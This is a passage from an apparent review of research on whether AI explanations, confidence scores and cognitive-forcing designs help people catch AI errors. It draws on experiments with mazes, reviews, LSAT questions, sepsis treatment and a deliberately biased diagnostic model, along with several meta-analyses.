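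The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of explanations on agreement varied significantly with difficulty (p = .039), but their effect on accuracy did not (p = .118). When Zhang and colleagues divided the biographies into easy, medium and hard groups, they found no significant difference between the two forms of AI support in any group. Even on easy biographies, people given explanations made the same mistakes as the AI more often than people who had no AI.

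Both results can hold because "hard" means different things in the two experiments. A large maze takes a lot of work, but it has one clear answer that anyone patient can find. Highlighting the path removes most of that work and still lets people see whether the answer is wrong. A biography is hard when more than one profession seems plausible, even if it takes no longer to read than an easy one. If the AI answers "physician" and highlights "hospital" and "patients", a reader who can't tell whether the person is a physician or a surgeon learns nothing, because both words fit both professions. The explanation fails one of the conditions for a one-step check because it doesn't include the information that would settle the question.

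In the formula, a larger maze raises *s*, the effort of solving it alone, while the highlighted path keeps *v* low and *d* high. An ambiguous biography lowers *d* and *h*, because the reader is worse at noticing and correcting mistakes. Suppose *s* is 1 for a biography and the other assumed numbers stay the same. For a clear biography, the limit is 0.2 × 0.9 × (9.5 − 1) = 1.53. If ambiguity cuts *d* to 0.3 and *h* to 0.5, the limit drops to 0.2 × 0.3 × (5 − 1) = 0.24.

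Many professional decisions are hard in the second sense. Zhang and colleagues give the example of medical images, where one scan is no more complex than another but the diagnosis may be much less clear. They think explanations of how a model works could still be useful when people make many easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation. For difficult decisions, they suggest information from the field, such as references to medical literature, or software that helps people compare several hypotheses without recommending one.

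### Making people think first

Designers can also try to make people engage with the explanations they already have. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed the idea of cognitive forcing from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt quick, intuitive judgement at the moment of decision.

Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested four substitutes, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. One group had no AI, and two groups saw the suggestions and explanations at once, in one case with a confidence score when the AI was uncertain. The other three groups each had a forcing design:

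- **On demand:** the suggestion and explanation appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- **Update:** the participant decided alone, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change the answer.
- **Wait:** the participant waited 30 seconds for the suggestion and explanation.

The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but participants still accepted some wrong suggestions when they would have decided better alone. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the forcing designs also reduced reliance on right suggestions, and overall performance did not differ significantly.

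Forcing makes blind acceptance less convenient. The update design has the strongest effect, because users do the task before seeing the AI's answer. Comparing the two answers then takes little extra effort, but the AI has saved them no time. Experiments that use this design to measure reliance may therefore find less overreliance than occurs with ordinary software, which usually shows the recommendation straight away.

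Later work left out part of the explanation so that users had to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this in two experiments, comparing no explanation, a partial one and a full one. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network of points joined by links of different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

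This result fits the cost model better than it fits the case for forcing. If people mainly needed a push to think, the partial explanation should have had the advantage. The result also gives some support to Fok and Weld's suggestion that a drawing of most of a path might save enough effort to be useful, although it concerns overreliance, not complementary performance.

Who benefits is less clear. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing most helped people with a high "need for cognition", a personality trait that describes how motivated someone is to make a mental effort. The 2025 experiments also found that these people gained more from explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no such pattern on large mazes. On medium mazes, an exploratory analysis suggested the opposite, that highlighting made less difference to people who scored high on the trait. This may be because using a highlighted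 path takes so little effort that people who dislike effort can do it too.

These experiments used paid online workers, who had little to lose from a mistake. Even the larger bonus in the maze experiments was only 50 cents. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, told Communications of the ACM for its article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* that users of consumer software usually abandon systems that demand mental effort, but he expects professionals in fields such as medicine and law to put up with more friction. Higher stakes raise *b* in the formula, but professionals may also have less time, which raises *v*. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which clinicians had no time to engage with feature-importance explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation.

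People may also get used to a forcing design and learn to click through it. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that researchers have mostly tested cognitive forcing and similar methods within single sessions. But a loan officer would face the same button or delay on every application for months.

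## When does an explanation say no more than the model's confidence score?

A user can check a highlighted path through a maze by seeing whether it crosses a wall, but many explanations give the user nothing similar to check. Suppose a loan officer's screen reads "likely to default, 81%" and adds a chart of the inputs behind the prediction. The officer now knows more about the model, but may be no better able to judge whether this applicant will repay. If so, the chart is restated confidence, which is an explanation that gives the user no more information about whether the answer is right than the confidence score does.

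### What a confidence score shows

A model that sorts cases into categories usually computes a probability for each possible answer, and the confidence score is the highest of them. Even a well-calibrated score only indicates how often answers with that score are correct, not which of them are wrong.

Developers can often correct poor calibration after training. Bansal and colleagues did this for RoBERTa, a language model they had trained to classify reviews. They used isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with the success rate observed for similar scores on a separate set of cases, without ever reversing the order of the scores. If only 70% of the answers in that set with a raw score near 95% are right, the new score for such answers is about 70%.

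A well-calibrated score can still be of little use. A model that is right on 80 of 100 cases could mark every answer 80% and be perfectly calibrated, but the user would have no reason to check one answer before another. A second model with the same accuracy might mark 50 answers 98% and the other 50 answers 62%. If 49 of the first group and 31 of the second are right, this model is also calibrated. Its scores are more useful because 19 of the 20 errors are in the group marked 62%, so the user knows which half to check first. Researchers call this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones discrimination.

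### What can a highlight add?

Suppose the user has the answer and the score, and software computes an explanation from the same model and case. The explanation can improve the user's judgement of that answer only if some feature of it is more common with wrong answers than with right ones, and the user knows this. They might know it because they understand the task, which is the intuition that Chen, Feng and colleagues found to be necessary in their proof, or because they have seen enough past cases to learn which explanations tend to accompany errors.

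Take 100 medical scans, with assumed numbers. The AI gives each of its answers a confidence of 90%, and 90 are right. Each scan also has a highlight on the area that most influenced the output. To someone who can't assess the highlights, any one answer still has a 90 in 100 chance of being right. A radiologist, however, might see that 10 of the highlights fall on an artefact, a mark produced by the scanner itself. Suppose that only 5 of those 10 answers are right:

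| Where the highlight falls | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a scanner artefact | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Elsewhere | 90 | 85 | 94% |
| All scans | 100 | 90 | 90% |

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds of error after seeing the highlight = odds of error before × (share of wrong answers with such a highlight ÷ share of right answers with one)

Before a person sees the highlight, the odds of an error are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Artefact highlights accompany 5 of the 10 wrong answers and 5 of the 90 right ones, so they are nine times as common among wrong answers. When the highlight is on an artefact, the odds of an error rise to 1 to 1.

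If 9 of the 10 answers with artefact highlights had been right, the highlights would be equally common among right and wrong answers. The ratio of those two rates would be 1, so the highlights would be restated confidence, even if a radiologist found them alarming.

The radiologist benefits from the warning only if they also do better than the AI on the suspicious scans. If they accept the AI's other 90 answers, reread these 10 scans and get 8 right, the number of correct answers rises from 90 to 93. If they get only 4 right, it falls to 89.

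Learning the pattern from experience would be slow. In 50 scans, a user would expect to see about five artefact highlights. If the model were wrong on two of those five scans, that could be chance, because two or more errors in five would occur about 8% of the time even if artefacts made no difference and the error rate were 10% throughout. The user also has to find out which answers were right, which may take months for a diagnosis and years for a loan.

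If software can recognise the artefacts, developers could use it to adjust the score, giving 50% to the 10 suspicious answers and 94% to the rest. The highlight would then no longer add information to the score. Whether an explanation only restates the model's confidence therefore depends on the score shown with it and on the user, as well as on the explanation.

### Explanations beside a confidence score

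Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations improve decisions when people already have a confidence score. In most earlier experiments, the AI had been much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people copy it improved their results. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with the AI, but the AI alone scored 87.0%. Bansal and colleagues instead selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people had been in pilot tests:

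| Task | Cases | AI alone | People alone, in pilot tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a beer review positive or negative? | 50 | 84% | 87% |
| Is an Amazon book review positive or negative? | 50 | 84% | 85% |
| Logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) | 20 | 65% | 67% |

The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers and had about 100 in each group after screening. On each task, one group had no AI, another saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and the remaining groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was either a feature-importance explanation that highlighted influential words or a convincing phrase that one of the researchers had picked. For the LSAT questions, it was a short written argument based on a test-preparation book. Participants learned after each case whether they had been right.

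People with the confidence score outperformed both the AI and people working alone on all three tasks, a result called complementary performance. Adding explanations did not significantly raise accuracy further. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the confidence score and 88% with the score plus highlights supporting the AI's answer. On both the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

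The score was hard to improve on because it already showed where most of the errors were. The AI misjudged eight of the 50 beer reviews, and seven of those were among the 25 with the lowest confidence. Someone who accepted the AI's answers on the other 25 would get 24 right. If they judged the low-confidence reviews without help, at the 82% accuracy of unaided participants, they would average 20.5 right. The total is 44.5 out of 50, or 89%, which matches the accuracy of the group shown confidence scores. This is a rough calculation, since people probably find low-confidence reviews harder than average too.

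The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw highlights for its answer did about 5% better than people who saw only the score. Most of the AI's mistakes on books were on reviews people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

The LSAT arguments had a similar weakness, although one of the researchers wrote them, not the model. Every option had a supporting argument, so readers saw one for the AI's answer whether or not it was right. To benefit, they had to find the flaw in the argument for a wrong answer, which is much of the work of answering the question.

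Bansal and colleagues also tried a design in which the AI's confidence score determined the type of explanation. People saw an explanation of only the AI's answer when confidence was high, but also saw a case for the alternative when it was low. They agreed with the AI's low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues also found no evidence that written rationales helped people tell right advice from wrong. The rationales' effect on acceptance did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice (p = .387).

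### A chart that contains the confidence score

Some explanations contain the confidence score in a form that users are unlikely to notice. The bar charts that Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested are an example. The lengths of the bars came from the Shapley method, which divides a prediction among the inputs so that:

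model output = base value + sum of the contributions of all the inputs

The base value is the model's output for an average case. Suppose the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, and that its output is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". With assumed numbers, two people's charts might contain these values:

| | Person A | Person B |
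|---|---|---|
| Base value | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Marital status | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Occupation | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Years of education | −0.7 | +0.8 |
| Sum | +0.2 | +2.2 |
| Confidence in "above $50,000" | 55% | 90% |

Anyone can recover the confidence score by adding up the bars. But the longest bar is the same in both charts and looks equally sensible in each. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suspect that their participants looked at that bar.

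Their first experiment tested confidence scores without charts. In it, 72 online workers predicted incomes from 1994 US census data. They practised on 20 cases and then judged 40, chosen evenly from five levels of model confidence. On each case they made their own prediction, saw information from the AI, and then chose between their prediction and the model's. Some saw the model's confidence as a frequency, such as "correct 8 times out of 10" on similar people. Some had to decide whether to use the model's prediction without seeing it.

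Participants who weren't shown the confidence score chose the model's prediction about equally often at every level of confidence. Those who were shown the score chose the prediction more often when confidence was above 80%, whether or not they could see the prediction. The score therefore had its intended effect on when people relied on the model.

In the second experiment, nine new participants saw the bar chart instead of the score. The chart contained all the information in the score, but participants apparently didn't use it. They switched to the model's prediction about as often as people who saw only the prediction (p = .66), and no more often when the model was confident. People who saw the score switched significantly more often than either group. Each of the three groups had only nine people, so a modest benefit from the charts could easily have gone undetected, but there was no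 sign of one.

### More certainty without more accuracy

An explanation can also make people more confident in a decision without improving it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed participants the AI's answer and its explanation one after the other to separate their effects. The 27 participants were master's students in science and technology who were paid for each correct answer. They solved up to 16 RAVEN puzzles, choosing from eight options the panel missing from a grid of shapes.

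For each puzzle, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. They could change their answer at both later stages, and they rated their confidence at every stage. In one block of puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, gave the answer and a written rationale. In the other, an image model called DCNet gave the answer, with a heatmap of the areas that most affected its output.

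| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI information | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only when an explanation was added, which didn't improve their accuracy further. Accuracy on puzzles where the AI was wrong stayed at 33.7%, though it should have risen if the explanations had exposed mistakes. Where the AI was right, accuracy went from 64.8% to 62.0%, a difference too small to mean much.

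The study was small, and the explanation always came last, after people had already answered twice, so they may not have wanted to change their answer again. The rise in confidence doesn't appear in every experiment. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that people were slightly more confident with an AI than without one, but found no evidence that explanations added to this. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's confidence in their decisions averaged 5.78 out of 7 with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, 5.70 with an explanation of its verdict and 5.78 with no explanation. In all three conditions, people were more confident when the AI's stated certainty was high.

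The length of an explanation can matter too. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right. Participants saw the models' written rationales but not their confidence scores, which the researchers calculated from each model's internal probabilities. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, but these models are now several generations old.

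In the first experiment, the models wrote their rationales in their usual style. The researchers measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' own scores had AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, but the participants' estimates reached only about 0.59 to 0.60, so most of the information in the models' scores did not reach the participants. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

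In the second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the rationales. Each one began with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, with a median of nine words, gave only the answer and the statement of certainty.

People gave higher estimates when the wording was more certain and when the rationale was longer, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long rationales and 0.57 for the nine-word statements. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's actual confidence. The comparison still suggests that the reasons made the answers more convincing without helping these readers judge them. Most of the readers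 were not experts, so the information argument would predict much the same result.

### When written reasons add something

Cohen and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a later study, in which 80 students answered ten LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI got six right. Twenty participants saw only the AI's answer. Three other groups of 20 each saw the answer and one addition, which was either the AI's written rationale, an expert's argument for the AI's answer, or the AI's probability for each option.

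| What participants saw | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert argument | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and written rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People with the written rationale followed more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so the rationale did more than make the AI persuasive. They were also more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. But the study had no group working without the AI, so it can't show that people and the AI did better together than either would alone (complementary performance).

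The probabilities helped little because ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers. Participants could test the rationale with their own reasoning, for example by checking whether a conclusion followed from a premise. This fits the information argument, which allows that explanations can help when readers can assess them.

The result needs replication because it depends heavily on the rationales for four wrong answers. The paper also reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for correcting wrong answers, so one of them may be a mistake.

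Written rationales helped much less in another of the team's experiments, where 100 students solved ten RAVEN puzzles, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Students who saw the AI's answer and a written rationale corrected 16.2% of its mistakes, while those who saw the answer and probabilities corrected 37.5%. The differences among the AI-assisted groups were not quite significant (p = .055), and their overall accuracy was similar. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal reasons suit verbal problems better than visual ones, but the two studies also used different models, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

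### Is restated confidence useful anyway?

A supporter of explanations could reply that restated confidence is useful if the score is well calibrated. Chatbots usually answer without a score, so a phrase like "I am somewhat sure" may be the user's only sign of the model's confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues simulated a chatbot whose wording matches its internal confidence by reanalysing only the responses in their second experiment where the two agreed, so that "not sure" accompanied low scores and "sure" accompanied high ones. Participants' estimates were better calibrated than with the usual rationales, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because the match came from filtering the data, the researchers did not test people who could learn over time that the wording was reliable.

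Even then, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they rejected its answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's study, confidence scores likewise improved people's choice of when to rely on the model but not the accuracy of their final decisions, because people were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence.

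A confidence score can produce complementary performance only if the person does better than the AI on some of its low-confidence cases. The model that marks 50 answers 98% and 50 answers 62% gets 80 right in total. Someone who accepts the first group and decides the second alone, getting 75% right, averages 49 + 37.5 = 86.5 correct decisions. If they could get only 55% of the second group right, they would do best to accept all the AI's answers, and the score would make no difference to the result.

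Restating a confidence score is also less useful, or even harmful, when the score is poorly calibrated. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people relied too little on an AI that understated its confidence, so they gained less accuracy from using it.

An average can mislead in a similar way. In the staged RAVEN experiment, the screen showed the AI's past accuracy as about 76% for both DCNet and Claude, a rough summary of 87.9% for DCNet and 62.5% for Claude. The published percentages also imply that the AI was right in only 108 (52%) of the 206 trials that the researchers used to compare right and wrong advice.

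Even a well-calibrated score can combine badly with the user's own judgement. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that in some situations a rational person can never make the best decisions with calibrated scores. To see how this might happen, suppose an AI marks 100 scans "tumour, 80%", and 80 of the patients have tumours. The doctor also suspects a tumour on 50 of the scans and doubts it on the other 50. The same harmless shadow misleads both the doctor and the AI, so only 35 of the 50 suspected tumours (70%) are real, compared with 45 of the 50 doubted ones (90%). If a biopsy is worthwhile only when the chance of a tumour is above 75%, the doctor should order one where they doubt a tumour and not where they suspect one, but no sensible doctor would do that with only the 80% score to go on.

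The paper shows that the problem disappears if the score is calibrated separately for each level of the user's own confidence. An 80% score would then be accurate whether or not the doctor suspects a tumour. Data from four tasks with two possible answers each suggest that people decide better when scores are closer to this ideal, though the comparison is between different tasks. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows theoretically that perfect alignment between the user's confidence and the model's can make it easier to learn how best to combine them.

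An explanation that only restates the model's confidence can't help users find the errors it makes with high confidence. One of the AI's eight mistakes on the beer reviews was in the high-confidence half, where a user following the score would have accepted it. Users need other evidence to find such errors. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI systems, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%, while the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched.

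## Do explanations raise trust, and do they improve decisions?

Across many studies, explanations are associated with slightly higher trust, but on average they do little to make decisions more accurate. Results vary widely between studies. In one experiment, explanations sharply reduced factory workers' errors, while in another they did little to protect clinicians from a biased AI.

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024, focusing on AI that does not generate text or images. The average correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), so explainability accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in trust (the correlation squared). Chance explains only about a fifth of the differences between the studies' results (I² = 78%). The estimated spread suggests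 that the true correlation ranges from about 0 to 0.4, depending on the setting.

A correlation can't show that explanations cause trust, since people who already trust a system may rate its explanations more highly. The paper also has some inconsistencies. For example, Atf and Lewis excluded studies that did not report suitable statistics, but they state that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust by qualitative methods such as interviews.

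One project they describe suggests why the link is weak. In 2019, Cech and Wagner worked with residents of a district in Vienna on a tool that showed people their carbon footprints. The residents liked the detailed account of how the tool calculated the figures, but they trusted it mainly because researchers, rather than a company, had built it.

Even when trust rises, decisions may not improve. In the loan experiment from *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, people who trusted the AI more followed it more. They corrected more of their mistakes when the AI was right, but gave up more of their right answers when it was wrong. Overall, trust had no significant correlation with accuracy.

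### Placebo explanations

Fok and Weld report that adding an explanation can increase trust in an AI's recommendations, whatever the explanation's quality. Eiband and colleagues studied this in 2019 with placebo explanations, which are worded like reasons but contain no information. On a loan screen, a placebo might read, "This applicant is likely to default because our analysis of the application indicates a high risk of default."

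If a placebo explanation raises trust as much as a real one, the real one's content isn't what raises trust. That content could still improve people's decisions, but a trust questionnaire wouldn't measure this. Researchers therefore need to compare how real and placebo explanations affect the accuracy of people's decisions as well as their trust.

Some medical studies have used explanations that were uninformative or wrong. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), physicians saw the same explanations for a patient scenario whether the AI's advice was safe or dangerous. They could not detect dangerous advice from the explanation alone and had to notice that the two did not fit. The paper lists this as a limitation of its design.

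*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) compared the effects of good and faulty explanations on clinicians. Researchers made the faulty ones by shuffling which patient details went with which contributions to the recommended dose, and clinicians saw them in ten cases without knowing they were faulty. The comparison used a single score that combined the accuracy of the doses with the clinicians' confidence, so it can't show whether an explanation changed the doses or only how sure the clinicians felt about them.

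### Fok and Weld's 29 results

Fok and Weld list 29 results from 25 papers to support their claim about verification. For each result, they mark whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether there was complementary performance.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Was there complementary performance? | Results | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 | Loans, reoffending, fraud, fake reviews |
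| No | Yes, but also without explanations | 3 | Bansal and colleagues' review and logic tasks, and an image task with similar images as explanations |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | Mazes, trivia, questions about Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions |

Five of the 29 explanations were marked as verifiable, and they are exactly the five in the bottom row. Someone choosing five at random would have a 1 in 118,755 chance of picking the same ones.

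But Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged whether each explanation "allows verification", and this could easily have influenced them. They also describe verifiability as a matter of degree, while the table allows only yes or no.

Two entries show how much room Fok and Weld had for judgement. Parrish and colleagues tested written rationales on multiple-choice questions about long texts, as did Bowman and colleagues. Fok and Weld mark only Bowman and colleagues' rationales as verifiable. Those rationales were interactive, which may well have made them easier to check, but someone who had not seen the results might have given both sets the same mark.

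Other choices are debatable too. The table lists the maze experiments as showing complementary performance, although their results don't establish it. It also omits the 2023 experiment by Chen, Liao and colleagues in which similar past cases helped people overrule the model, even though Fok and Weld cite it elsewhere as an exception. They could call those past cases verifiable because they came with the true answers, or unverifiable because a past case can't prove the answer to a new one. If the cases are unverifiable, the experiment would break the pattern.

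Many of the 21 negative results also come from similar studies. Seventeen tested feature-importance explanations, and several used the same tasks, such as predicting income or reoffending. All five positive results involved puzzles or questions with a known answer. The table would fit almost as well with the simpler theory that explanations help with puzzles and factual questions but not with predictions about people.

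Every result in the table with a verifiable explanation also shows complementary performance. Fok and Weld's theory allows for exceptions, because people may not bother to check the explanation, or may lack the skill to solve the case after they reject the AI's answer. The two Wikipedia studies that Vasconcelos and colleagues stopped early might have been exceptions. If researchers tend to abandon studies like these, a table of published results will make verifiable explanations look more reliable than they are.

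An independent test would measure verifiability before anyone knew whether the explanation improved decisions:

1. One group of people sees cases with the AI's recommendation, half of them with the explanation, and judges whether each recommendation is right. The researchers record their accuracy and how long they take.
2. The researchers calculate how much time or accuracy each explanation adds, and publish a prediction about which ones will produce complementary performance.
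3. A different group makes the actual decisions on new cases. Some work alone, some see the AI's answer and confidence score, and some also see the explanation.

The theory would be doubtful if explanations that made checking much easier were no more likely than others to produce complementary performance. The test should cover several types of task, so that the results don't just reflect the difference between puzzles and predictions. It should also compare explanations for the same task that differ in how easy they are to check, as the maze experiments did with highlighted paths and written directions.

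Explanations may also fail so often because they do not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer, so users would have to decide whether to trust the explanation as well as the answer. But Fok and Weld cite two studies in which faithfulness did not seem to matter, because people decided about equally well with simpler models that need no after-the-fact explanation.

### What the meta-analyses found

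*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 74 papers, so it does not depend on a few authors' choice of examples. The papers were published between January 2020 and June 2023, when most of the AI systems were not generative. Many of the experiments compared several designs or measures, which gave 370 effect sizes in total.

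They found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (g = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a slight correction for small samples. If people's accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 would mean a loss of 2.3 points.

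Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference:

| What people saw | Effect sizes | g, compared with the better of person and AI | g, compared with the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |
| Explanation | 142 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) |
| No confidence score | 269 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) | 0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) |
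| Confidence score | 101 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) | 0.59 (0.47 to 0.71) |

The researchers suggest that the field should pay less attention to explanations and confidence scores and more to whether the person or the AI is better at the task. When people were better alone, the combination gained 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better alone, the combination lost 0.54 relative to the AI alone.

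The figures for explanations are weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because they mostly compare different experiments, which may also differ in their tasks and participants. The analysis also records only whether an explanation was present, so it groups a highlighted maze path with a chart that nobody can check. Fok and Weld's theory would predict an average effect close to zero in a sample where most explanations cannot be checked.

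The average is also a poor guide to any one system. The true effects had an estimated variance of 1.19, or a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss. Differences between users may account for some of this variation. Farmer and Ho (2025), in *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity*, found that the benefit of a type of explanation in a geography-guessing task depended on people's experience and on how open they were to new ideas, a standard personality trait.

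*Explain To Decide* (2023) summarises an earlier meta-analysis of 44 studies from nine papers. The meta-analysis found that people performed better with an AI that explained its answers than without AI, but no better than with the AI's answer alone. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the AI's advice rather than its explanation.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is the largest and most recent analysis. Its AI agents searched for experiments with generative AI, read the papers and extracted the data, and by October 2026 they had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As before, people working with AI did better overall than people alone (an effect size of 0.53) but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (−0.35). This time, however, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

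The researchers report no similar result when the comparison is with the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, so an effect in that comparison would have been harder to detect. If the AI is usually better than the person, explanations would also produce this pattern by persuading people to follow its advice.

It is too early to rely on this result. The researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the differences they found as ideas for future experiments. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can mean that small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on a different company's model, checked the figures extracted from another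 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

### Clinicians with a biased AI

The clinical studies test whether professionals can use explanations to catch an AI's mistakes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

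They diagnosed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the researchers used a standard model, and for the other three a model with a deliberate, systematic bias. Half the clinicians also saw explanations based on the X-ray image. Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI, and the table shows how far each type of advice changed this, in percentage points:

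| AI model | Predictions alone | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the interval for this difference ran from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations may therefore have been useless, or they may have prevented much of the 11.3-point loss. Even at the top of the interval, they would not have prevented all of it.

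This is evidence against the idea that a bad explanation warns an expert about a bad answer. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations openly showed that the biased model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Many participants may not have known how to interpret a highlight on a bone. Those who realised the model was unreliable still had to make the diagnosis themselves, and clinicians diagnosing on their own were wrong about a quarter of the time.

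The figures also give a rough idea of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. If a share *q* of patients received biased predictions and the rest received standard ones, the average effect of the predictions alone would be:

2.9 × (1 − q) − 11.3 × q

Without explanations, the AI would do more harm than good if more than about 20% of patients received a biased prediction. With explanations, that limit rises to about a third, but the differences between the two groups are uncertain, so the improvement may not be real.

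### Following part of the advice

Doctors sometimes accept only part of a recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) had 24 intensive care clinicians use an AI that recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the AI, but their agreement with its specific recommendations varied.

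The clinicians thought aloud while deciding on treatment for four patient cases. HospiMedica's *AI-Based System to Recommend Clinical Treatments for Sepsis Patients in ICU*, a trade-press report on the study, describes four kinds of behaviour. Some clinicians ignored the AI, some consistently accepted at least part of its advice, and some considered each recommendation before accepting or rejecting it. Most were in a fourth group, which the researchers call "negotiate", and accepted some parts of a recommendation while rejecting or delaying others. For example, a doctor might give the recommended fluids at once but wait to see whether the patient also needs a drug.

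Standard measures of reliance do not capture partial agreement well. If a doctor follows half of a recommendation, a researcher who counts only full agreement will record a rejection, and one who counts any agreement will record an acceptance. Neither result shows whether the doctor relied on the AI appropriately, because that depends on which half was right.

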